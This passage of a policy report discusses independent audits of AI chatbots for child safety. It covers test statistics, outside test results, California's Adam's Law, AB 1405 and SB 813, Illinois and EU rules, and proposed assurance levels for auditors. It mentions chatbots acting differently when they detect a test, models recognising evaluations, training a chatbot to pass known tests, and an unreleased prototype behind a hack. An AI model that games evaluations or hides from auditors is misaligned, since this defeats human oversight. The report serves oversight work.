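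The bound assumes that the conversations are independent and that the grader misses nothing, and neither is likely to be true. If an auditor runs 100 simulated teenagers 300 times each, conversations with the same teenager will resemble one another. With a correlation of only 0.05 between them, the 30,000 conversations would give only as much information as about 1,900 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 0.01% to 0.16%. The four graders that Bentley and colleagues tested caught 77% to 85% of what clinicians rated highly harmful. With a grader like these, an auditor would need 35,000 to 39,000 clean conversations, instead of 30,000, to reach the 0.01% bound.

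In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how much a test with no failures should change beliefs about a system's failure rate. After 520 trials with no failures, the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3. An auditor can therefore learn a lot about common failures from a test of this size, but almost nothing about rare ones.

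Searching for rare failures is more efficient than waiting for them to appear in ordinary prompts. A skilled tester changes tactics in response to the chatbot and returns to whatever nearly worked. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If such a campaign finds nothing, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean ordinary prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. However, searching can't show how often ordinary teenagers would encounter the failure. An auditor should use both methods and report the results separately.

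### Real conversations and the operator's records

The auditor should also sample real conversations, but very few of them involve a crisis. Each week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users express suicidal intent, according to the OpenAI research covered in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. If the rate were similar among children, a week's conversations from 10,000 randomly chosen children's accounts would include those of about 15 children in crisis.

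Drawing two samples makes more sense. The auditor can use the first, taken from conversations that the operator's crisis detector flagged, to check whether the chatbot responded properly. The second, taken from unflagged conversations, can be used to find crises the detector missed. If the detector misses one crisis in ten, only about 1 in 6,700 of the unflagged accounts would contain a missed crisis, so the auditor would have to run a broader screen over the unflagged conversations, accept many false alarms, and have clinicians read the conversations it picked out.

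Children's conversations with chatbots are often very private. Software can remove names, schools and places, although a distinctive story may still identify someone. Clinicians can then read the transcripts on the operator's premises without taking copies. Adam's Law allows the operator to impose both conditions. The auditor should choose the sample, or at least write the query that selects it, because the operator could leave out the worst conversations. Anonymised patterns like those Transluce received expose less about any one child, but they don't include the replies an auditor would need to score.

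The auditor also has to examine the crisis detector. The emergency duties in Adam's Law begin only when the operator "determines" that a threat is credible and imminent, so an operator whose detector rarely flags such threats will have few alerts to send. The auditor should therefore find out who set the detector's threshold, on what evidence, and whether it has changed since. The auditor can also compare the test conversations with the operator's log. If 200 simulated teenagers describe an imminent threat and the log shows 170 alerts, the system missed 15% of the threats.

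An auditor can use incident records to assess whether the operator learns from its failures. Adam's Law requires a public channel through which outsiders can report a child-safety incident to the operator. The auditor can pick 20 reports and check when each arrived, who read it, what they changed, and whether the same kind of conversation still goes wrong. The auditor should be concerned if a product with millions of young users has no incidents in its log.

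### Retesting after an update

All these results apply to the version the auditor tested. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API version of a model twice, two months apart, and its behaviour had completely reversed. Liao and colleagues point out that companion apps change without public version numbers, so an outsider may not know there is anything new to test.

After an update, the auditor should run the old scenarios again for a direct comparison, along with some new ones. If the chatbot improves only on the old scenarios, the operator may have trained it to pass the test, which is a good reason to keep scenarios secret. Mock and colleagues withheld their full scenarios because some contained requests for suicide methods or disclosures of abuse.

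Small daily tests could catch changes that the operator doesn't announce. Suppose a chatbot normally fails 1% of the time, and the auditor runs 100 conversations a day and investigates whenever four or more fail. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once every eight weeks. If an update raised the failure rate to 5%, the auditor would have about a 74% chance of noticing on the first day.

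### What outside tests have found

The best-known tests from 2025 already look dated. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025) reported that RAND researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The chatbots generally handled the most and least risky questions well, but Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reported that they were less consistent on those in between. The researchers asked each question separately, so the study couldn't show how the chatbots respond later in a conversation.

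In April 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab tested Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companion products. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) concluded that nobody under 18 should use them. Harrison Dupré's *Fundamentally Unsafe* describes how the two groups then sent thousands of messages to ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Claude from teen test accounts. Education Week (2025) reported that the chatbots did well on short scripted prompts with clear warning signs, but were much more likely to give problematic replies in longer, more realistic conversations.

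In May 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) opened a Youth AI Safety Institute to test children's AI products and publish the results. In August Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with dozens of models. It found that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but that most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent.

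The SAFE-Teen results from November 2026 are the most useful for Adam's Law, because they concern teenagers and cover several of its duties. Mock and colleagues ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, about half of them with an added instruction that the user was aged 13 to 17 and needed particular protections. With the instruction, the failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9% overall, from 54% to 15% for emotional dependence, and from 26% to 5% for romantic or sexual boundaries. But the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of applicable cases, and they overstepped on mental-health diagnosis in 60%.

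Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. More versions meant more chances to fail, so these percentages don't measure the chance that one conversation goes wrong. They also tested through APIs with their own instruction, and an operator's real teen product might do better or worse. The differences between criteria are more informative than the totals. A simple instruction did a great deal to stop chatbots from acting like a girlfriend or boyfriend, but little to make them notice a hint.

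The reasoning that some models write out before they reply offers a clue to the reason. Replies failed 66% of the time when this reasoning didn't mention the risk, 58% when it mentioned the risk but didn't include a plan for every step the criterion called for, and 14% when it did both. In some cases the reasoning left out a step, almost always because the teenager had already refused help.

Between May and July 2026, Liao and colleagues, most of them at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested eight chatbots in the form the public uses. They simulated six users, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl, first with suicidal thoughts and then with a suicide plan. Each chatbot had 120 conversations, and an AI grader counted nine kinds of harmful behaviour.

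| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Coverage of crisis referrals was also far lower for the companion apps (5.4%) than for the general assistants (82.9%). Recognising a crisis didn't guarantee a safe response. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still behaved harmfully in most of them. The companion apps got worse when the user moved from thoughts to a plan, with Replika's average rising from 6 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation to 18.

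The exact figures call for some caution. Experts reviewed the grader's definitions, but Liao and colleagues didn't report comparing its scores with clinicians' readings of the same conversations. The simulated users also lived in Singapore, and some used Singlish, the local variety of English. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 (20 conversations against 12) could easily be chance. But these problems are unlikely to explain the gap between 10% and more than 75%. Another team role-played teenagers in crisis and also found that companion chatbots performed worse than general assistants, according to Scimex's *Popular chatbots aren't ready to support teens in crisis*.

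### What behavioural tests miss

None of these tests lasted long enough to observe a child becoming dependent on a chatbot, which may take months, because their conversations ran to 20 or 30 turns at most. A test can establish whether a chatbot encourages a teenager to rely on it, which Adam's Law addresses, but not whether the teenager stops seeing friends. An auditor could use the operator's data to check how many children reach the daily limit, how many chat after midnight, and whether either figure grows the longer they have had an account. But heavy use could be a result of loneliness as well as a cause. If the operator has turned on a feature such as memory for a random half of its older teenage users, comparing the two halves would provide much better evidence.

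Simulated teenagers can also differ from real ones in ways that nobody has noticed. The SAFE-Teen clinicians all practised in the United States and wrote about the kinds of cases they had seen, and no adolescents checked the simulated messages. Teenagers who never see a clinician may talk about suicide differently. An auditor who has both simulated and real conversations can compare the chatbot's failure rates. If it misses 5% of hints in the simulated conversations and 15% in the real ones, the simulated hints are probably too easy to detect.

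A chatbot may behave differently when it detects a test, so a passing result is weaker evidence if the chatbot could have detected the audit.

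## What do the audit laws of 2026 require?

Adam's Law requires an audit of the operator's internal controls, the routines a company uses to make sure it complies, but doesn't oblige the auditor to run any of these tests. For example, an operator might have a rule that no update reaches children's accounts until it has passed a set of crisis tests and a named manager has approved it. An auditor would look for the test results and the approval for each update. If the crisis tests contain only blunt statements, the operator's paperwork could all be in order while its chatbot still misses one hint in ten.

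California enacted two other laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. Illinois enacted a law in July that requires yearly audits of frontier developers.

### Which operators need an audit, and what it covers

Until 2032, Adam's Law requires audits only for operators that had gross revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. That probably exempts most companies whose main product is a companion app. Those apps did much worse than general assistants in the tests by Liao and colleagues, so for the first few years the audits will mostly cover products that outside testers have found safer.

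The audit duty also leaves out operators that bar children. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law on the ground that it doesn't allow users under 18. Character.AI has also announced a ban on minors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. These companies still have to determine their users' ages and publish how they do it, but no auditor will check how many minors get through. This is a serious gap, because the exemption makes sense only if the age check works.

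Where the duty applies, the auditor must report whether the operator has "established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law. The report must describe the policies for each duty, the steps the operator took against the risks it found, and any material deviation from the law, with an explanation. It must also assess the internal controls, including whether the operator has put senior staff with real authority in charge of them.

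The report must document tests of the operator's safety measures, but these can be the operator's own tests. An auditor might satisfy the clause's literal wording by reading the results without ever opening the chatbot. But it would be hard for the auditor to state honestly that the operator had followed its crisis protocol without seeing how the chatbot responds to someone in a crisis.

### When the audits happen

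An operator whose chatbot is already public must have its first audit by 1 January 2029, 18 months after the main duties begin. A chatbot that comes out after that date needs an audit before release. Audits then repeat every two years. One audit can cover a set of comparable chatbots, and an operator can reuse an audit done for another law if the scope is substantially similar.

An update can bring the next audit forward. If an operator plans a substantial modification and its risk assessment shows an increased risk to children, it needs an audit before releasing the new version to the public. The operator does that assessment itself, so in practice it decides whether an outsider examines the update. An operator that replaced its model every month would release 24 models between scheduled audits, without an extra audit if each assessment found no increase in risk.

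### Who sees the report, and what follows from it

The operator must send a summary to the attorney general within 30 business days of receiving the report. A responsible officer of the company must attest that the summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The operator must also post a high-level summary on its website within 90 days of receiving the report.

The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", which the law doesn't define. The operator may redact trade secrets and private information if it explains why. The report then stays confidential, although the attorney general can use it to enforce the law. The best grounds for demanding a report may be in the report itself, so the attorney general will have to look for cause in a summary written by the operator, press coverage, and complaints from the public. The office must set up a channel for those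 complaints by 1 January 2028.

Adam's Law sets no pass mark for the audit and creates no certificate. A bad report doesn't trigger a fine or take the chatbot off the market, and the operator can still be sued after a good one. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. The attorney general can also ask a court to order changes. If a negligent failure in the crisis protocol affected 2,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $10 million. The penalty for skipping an audit is harder to work out, because the formula depends on the number of affected children and a missing audit affects no particular child.

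Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over breaches of the main safeguards, such as the crisis protocol and the measures against simulated romance, but not over a missing or careless audit. The audit therefore matters mostly as evidence, and its effect will depend on how often prosecutors ask for it.

### The perjury clause and AB 1405

The requirement in Adam's Law that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury will almost certainly never take effect, although the official digest at the head of the law mentions it. The Legislature wrote two versions of the audit section, under the same section number, because a separate bill on auditors, AB 1405, was still pending. The version with the perjury clause applies only if AB 1405 fails to take effect by 1 January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September, a day before he signed Adam's Law,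 and California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them.

The version that should apply has the same schedule and rules on summaries as the other version, but no perjury clause. It also omits the rules on the auditor's independence and competence, and the requirement to describe the audit's methods, name the staff and disclose their conflicts of interest. Legislators presumably left these out because AB 1405 has its own rules for auditors.

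*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) covers anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with California law on AI. From 1 January 2029, these auditors must register with the state's Government Operations Agency and submit a description of their services, any certifications they hold, and a standard operating procedure that refers to the auditing standards they use. They don't have to pass an examination, and the agency must state publicly that registration isn't an endorsement, so the registry is closer to a public list with conduct rules than to a licensing system.

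Under those rules, an auditor may not evaluate its own work or take on a client if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Its audit team must collectively have the necessary expertise. The final text forbids auditors from seeking or negotiating a job with an audited company during the audit, but omits an earlier draft's ban on working there for 12 months afterward.

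AB 1405 is also more specific than Adam's Law about what a report must contain. The auditor must give the results and the basis for them, suggest ways to fix each deficiency where appropriate, and sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. That could be the most useful part of the report, because a reader needs it to tell whether an auditor that reported no problems had enough evidence and access to find them. Adam's Law, however, doesn't require the operator to include the limitations in the summary it sends to the attorney general.

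AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints against them. The California Society of Certified Public Accountants had argued that checking AI systems is already part of its members' work, and had asked legislators to exempt them from new auditing rules under Adam's Law.

Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency can investigate, refer the auditor to the attorney general, or remove it from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. The law sets no fines, but an auditor that loses its registration can't sell these audits. Researchers who test a chatbot and publish what they find don't have to register, because they aren't auditing compliance controls.

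The first round of audits may be the least regulated because of the dates in the two laws. Large operators with chatbots already on the market must finish their first audits by 1 January 2029, the same day that registration becomes compulsory. AB 1405's conduct rules bind registered auditors. On a plain reading, someone who audits a chatbot in 2028 without registering would have to follow neither those rules nor the ones in the unused version of Adam's Law. The only remaining safeguard would be the definition of a child safety audit, which requires "an independent third-party auditor" but doesn't define "independent". The agency could close most of this gap by opening the registry early, if operators then chose registered auditors.

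### How the audit clause changed

California legislators had considered audits of companion chatbots before. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* describes a 2025 draft of the bill that required regular third-party audits and a published summary of the findings. Legislators removed the requirement before SB 243 passed. The trade association TechNet later said they did so after talks in which the industry explained how burdensome audits would be and how much proprietary information they might expose.

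The idea came back in a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*, which Common Sense Media and OpenAI created in January 2026 by merging two competing initiatives (Common Sense Media, 2026). It would have required companies to pay for yearly audits under detailed rules written by the attorney general. Auditors would have had to test the chatbot's actual replies using test accounts and try to provoke failures, but they could not have demanded access to children's real conversations.

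The proposal combined a demanding audit with a narrow standard. Companies would have had to assess risks of "severe harm", defined as significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Under this definition, a chatbot that left a child isolated and miserable but physically unhurt would not have caused severe harm, although separate provisions covered some kinds of manipulation. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC argued that the measure's protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that it was designed to protect OpenAI. The two sponsors put the measure on hold.

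Senator Steve Padilla's SB 1119, which became Adam's Law, adopted much of the measure's audit system and applied it to a broader set of harms. Several parts of that system were removed over the summer.

| | Ballot measure | SB 1119 in June 2026 | Adam's Law as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval between audits | One year | One year | Two years |
| Who writes the detailed audit rules | Attorney general | Attorney general | Nobody under this law; AB 1405 regulates auditors |
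| Must the auditor test the chatbot? | Yes | Depends on the attorney general's rules | Not explicitly |
| Does the attorney general get the full report? | Always | Always | On request, for cause |
| What researchers can see | Anonymised audit data, and some specific findings in confidence | Anonymised audit data, and reports in confidence | Only the public summary |
| What the public can see | Summaries of audits and a yearly report by the attorney general | A yearly report by the attorney general | A summary by the operator |

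The official digests collected by CalMatters (2026) show that much of this happened in two steps. Legislators first added the perjury clause and dropped the attorney general's yearly public report, but auditors would still have sent their reports straight to the attorney general. Under the last round of amendments, the full report stays with the operator unless the attorney general asks for it.

The supporters' main argument for audits was accountability. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, praised the bill for imposing some accountability on companies that profit from children. Two other supporters, Children Now and Encode, wanted a stronger bill. Not every advocate wanted more frequent audits. Oakland Privacy, which would support the bill if legislators amended it, recommended a two-year cycle.

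The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued in April that third-party audits generally don't advance safety and work only where standards are clear, which they aren't for a platform's effects on minors. They also complained that companies under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on large online platforms, must start a new audit as soon as one ends. The final law meets their two specific requests, that the Legislature define the role of audits itself instead of leaving it to the attorney general, and that the attorney general not be allowed to share reports with academics or advocacy organisations.

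TechNet objected that audits expose sensitive technical information to outsiders and don't necessarily improve safety more than robust internal evaluation does. It added that sending the reports to the attorney general would in effect force companies to disclose proprietary information to the government, even if the reports were nominally confidential.

The concern about confidentiality has some merit, because a report that explains exactly how a chatbot's safeguards fail could help people get around them. That is a reason to redact reports before they are shared widely, but a weaker reason to keep full reports from the attorney general, who enforces the law. The June draft already required the attorney general to keep them confidential. TechNet's claim about internal evaluation is true, but the public can't tell from an operator's own tests whether the operator reported them fairly.

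The loss of researcher access may be the most harmful change. If one auditor finds problems at every operator it examines and another finds none, researchers with access to the reports could work out whether the second auditor had easier clients or lower standards. Under the final law, they will have only the summaries that operators write about themselves.

It isn't clear who secured which change. Forlini reported that OpenAI lobbied to shape the bill, and that a company spokesperson described Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon as "equally involved" in the discussions. A source familiar with the talks called them intense at times but couldn't disclose which points were most contentious. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, welcomed the final bill, as did Adam Raine's parents in a statement released by Senator Padilla's office.

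### SB 813 and independent verification organizations

Newsom signed SB 813 on the same day as AB 1405. Neither law requires anyone to have an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) described the pair as part of California's "new audit requirements". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that a company doesn't need an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California.

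SB 813 instead creates a class of state-approved verifiers called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for becoming one by 1 January 2028. Applicants must show that they have the necessary expertise and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. Once the agency designates an IVO, companies can hire it to assess the risks of their systems. They may pay it market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO over problems such as conflicts of interest, misleading statements or poor cybersecurity.

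An IVO can look at risks that no statute mentions. For example, an operator might hire one to find out whether its chatbot makes lonely adults more dependent on it, even though Adam's Law protects only children. A private body can also revise its tests after a new kind of failure appears, without waiting for the Legislature to amend a law.

Earlier versions of SB 813 offered companies a much bigger incentive to take part. As first introduced, the bill would have let approved private bodies certify AI systems, and LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that could have protected the developers of certified models in civil cases. Such a presumption makes it harder for an injured person to win, so if a certifier had wrongly concluded that a system met the standard, people harmed by the system would have borne part of the loss.

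The final law keeps little of this. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. For example, if a family sues an operator over a child's injury and the operator cites an IVO's audit, the jury can treat the audit as a sign that the operator was careful and still find the operator liable. Defendants could probably have offered such evidence anyway, so the law mainly helps them by making it harder for the family's lawyers to keep the audit out of court.

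The bill also lost its central standard-setter. The January 2026 version, summarised in Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. That analysis names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model and has polled the public about it, as the bill's source. Under a later version, described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have written one set of standards for compliance with California law and another to recognise systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum. A parent could then have told an unusually safe chatbot from one that only complied with the law.

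As signed, SB 813 doesn't create a commission or require the state to set a safety standard for AI systems. The agency approves the verifiers, and the verifiers propose the tests. Two verifiers could therefore assess the same chatbot against different criteria and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking a rule. Common standards may still emerge, because the agency must consider existing ones and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. It is also uncertain which standards will count as "identified" under the law, and so which audits will carry weight in court.

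Because the legal benefit is so small, IVOs will need other sources of demand. For example, insurers or school districts might require an assessment. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework "voluntary" and "flexible". Both words are accurate, so the companies with the most to hide can choose not to take part.

### Illinois and Virginia

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed in July 2026, requires major frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year. It also sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. The audits support wider duties described in Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A developer must publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, and update it every year. The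 framework covers how the developer assesses and reduces those risks, protects its systems from intruders and governs itself. The developer must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new or modified frontier model.

The developer writes the framework, so an audit against it can show that the company kept its promises but not that the promises were adequate. A company that promised to test each model for help with biological weapons "where appropriate" could hardly fail the audit. Publishing the framework helps somewhat, because outsiders can criticise vague wording and compare the framework with those of other developers. The Illinois act goes further than publication by requiring an outside check, whereas METR could review Anthropic's risk report only because Anthropic agreed to it.

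A yearly audit also suits this kind of standard better than it suits a chatbot's behaviour. Test results may be out of date after the next update, but a company's arrangements for deciding whether a model is safe to release should outlast any one model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act already requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind, but California doesn't require an audit to check that they do. Of the two states, only Illinois requires frontier developers to be audited, though a developer could hire an IVO or a registered auditor voluntarily.

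The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on these bills, counts Virginia as the third state to lay a foundation for audits. Virginia's law, HB 797, requires JCOTS, the legislature's technology commission, to study how the state could license independent AI auditors and to recommend legislation. The coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. For now, Virginia does not license AI auditors or require anyone to hire them.

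### Federal proposals and the European Union

Every binding audit duty described so far comes from a state. Two federal bills, the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act, were still proposals in early December 2026, as was California's Assure Act, which dates from that month. When Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, he called on the federal government to pass strong national rules, according to StateScoop. In 2025, however, some Republicans in Congress and the Trump White House sought a moratorium on state regulation of AI, which OpenAI's policy chief then appeared to favour, Forlini reported. A federal moratorium broad enough to cover audits could suspend the duties in Adam's Law and the Illinois act before the first Californian audits are due.

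The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them for dangerous behaviour, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control over the AI. The act lets the companies do this testing themselves. Companies that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and failed to find any.

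The second exception is understandable while there are few qualified evaluators, but it means a shortage of them relaxes the commitment. Signatories send the outside evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. No American law described here gives a regulator the same explicit power to test a model.

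These European rules do little to protect a child using a companion chatbot. They apply to the model underlying the chatbot, and only if that model is among the most capable. An evaluator testing whether the model would help someone build biological weapons has no reason to check how the chatbot treats children.

### The laws compared

| Law | Who is checked | Against what | By whom | How often | Who sees the result, and what follows |
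|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law (California; signed September 2026) | Operators that admit children; until 2032, only those with revenue of at least $500 million | The law's child-safety duties | An independent auditor, who must be registered from 2029 | By 1 January 2029, then every two years, and before some risky updates | The attorney general and the public get summaries. No automatic penalty, but prosecutors can sue |
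| SB 813 (California; signed September 2026) | Any company that volunteers | Methods that the IVO proposes | A state-designated IVO | No fixed interval | The company need not publish it. A court can consider the audit but isn't bound by it |
| AB 1405 (California; signed September 2026) | Auditors of compliance with state AI law | Rules on conduct, competence and reporting | The Government Operations Agency, or the accountancy board for accountants | After a complaint | The agency can remove an auditor from the public registry or refer it to the attorney general |
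| AI Safety Measures Act (Illinois; signed July 2026) | Major frontier developers | The act's duties, including the developer's own published framework | An independent third party | Every year | The act has rules on publishing the results |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force; the code is voluntary) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Duties on systemic risk | The provider, plus outside evaluators if it has signed the code | Before release and during the model's life | The AI Office receives the reports. The Commission can investigate and fine |

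## How much must an auditor see inside an AI company?

California's AB 1405 will require auditors to report any material gaps in the access they had. Which gaps are material depends on the claim being audited. Anyone with an account can measure how often a companion chatbot refers a suicidal teenager to a crisis line, but an auditor needs the operator's records to check whether the operator tested the chatbot before the latest update.

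### What each kind of access can settle

| Access | A claim the auditor can verify | A claim the auditor can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The chatbot names a crisis line when a teenager mentions suicide outright | The operator tested this before release |
| Special test access, such as several versions of the model with safety filters on or off | The filters stop most of the harmful replies that the model would otherwise give | The public gets the version that the auditor tested |
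| Model internals: the numbers that make up the model (its weights) and the activity they produce | The model on the operator's servers is the one the auditor examined | The operator followed its own rules when it released the model |
| Training and safety records | The operator ran its crisis tests before release and reported the scores accurately | The records include every test it ran |
| Staff interviews | Staff outside the safety team know that the team can stop a release | The chatbot fails in fewer than 1% of crises |
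| Continuing monitoring | The failure rate hasn't risen since the audit | The company runs no other system outside the monitoring |

An auditor usually needs to combine several kinds of evidence. For example, a log may show that a manager approved an update on a Friday evening, and an interview may reveal that she had ten minutes to read 200 pages of test results.

Access to a model's internals can help an auditor even when the test is of behaviour. Models are getting better at recognising tests, according to Drew's *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They're Being Tested*. If a chatbot behaves well only because it has recognised a test, running more of the same tests won't expose the problem. A researcher with access to the internals can look for activity that accompanies this recognition, suppress it, and see whether the replies get worse. The technique is imprecise, so finding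 no change doesn't prove that the chatbot treats real children the same way.

The timing of an auditor's access also matters. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while a developer is using a model internally. For example, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Even a perfect audit of ChatGPT would therefore have missed it.

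### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for giving auditors this kind of access. It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check of whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. Under this definition, the auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical obstacles well, but their employers could also gain from more demand for audits.

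The proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent deleting important files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model
- harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, including emotional dependence and the facilitation of self-harm

Dependence and self-harm are central concerns with companion chatbots, but Brundage and colleagues found that the frontier AI laws of California and New York don't cover such harms.

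Auditors should examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models, because a correct finding about one system can give a false impression of the rest. A developer's best-known product may be well controlled while an internal model has far more freedom to act. A company may relax a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may still help with it when a larger system breaks the job into small steps. A company can protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal.

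The paper proposes four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels don't measure safety, so an auditor doing a level 3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
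| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; safety and incident records; interviews across several teams | That the samples are representative and the company isn't trying to deceive | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Several years | All model internals and training data; live monitoring; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
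| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice, and several separate audit teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor relies mostly on direct evidence, and might report that it reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. A level 2 audit can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but a company that wanted to hide a model probably could.

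Level 3 should catch most concealment. One of its tools, compute accounting, compares the computing a company could have done with the work it declares. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and it declares work that used 68 million. The missing 4 million chip-hours could be idle time and faults, or about 5,600 chips training an undisclosed model all month. The auditor would have to ask the company which explanation is right.

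Level 4 assumes that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. Its methods resemble those used to verify arms treaties, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China might need them.

For now, they recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. Their dates for reaching both depend on significant investment starting soon.

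### The levels applied to two companies

The paper doesn't discuss companies that only deploy other developers' models, such as an operator that builds a companion app on someone else's model. The levels are still useful for thinking about such an operator.

At level 1, an auditor could spend a month testing the chatbot with simulated teenagers, switch the filters off to see what they catch, and read the crisis protocol. That would reveal obvious failures. But an audit under Adam's Law covers whether the operator followed its policies, and a month of testing can't establish what staff did over the previous two years. For that, the auditor needs something like level 2, which would mean rerunning a sample of the operator's crisis tests, comparing release approvals with release dates, reading complaints, and interviewing the people who handle alerts.

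Some features of level 3 would also help, especially ongoing tests that catch a bad update between audits. Level 4 would add little, because a secret model isn't a danger to children using the app if they have no access to it. The operator may not have access to the internals of the model it rents, which is the larger difficulty. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model too.

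Hidden systems matter much more for a frontier developer. A level 1 audit could establish whether a public model readily helps with cyberattacks, but would reveal little about prototypes like the one in the Hugging Face hack. A level 2 auditor could find such a prototype if it appeared in the sampled logs or if an employee mentioned it. Only a level 3 auditor could say with much confidence that no major training run had escaped notice.

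### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack

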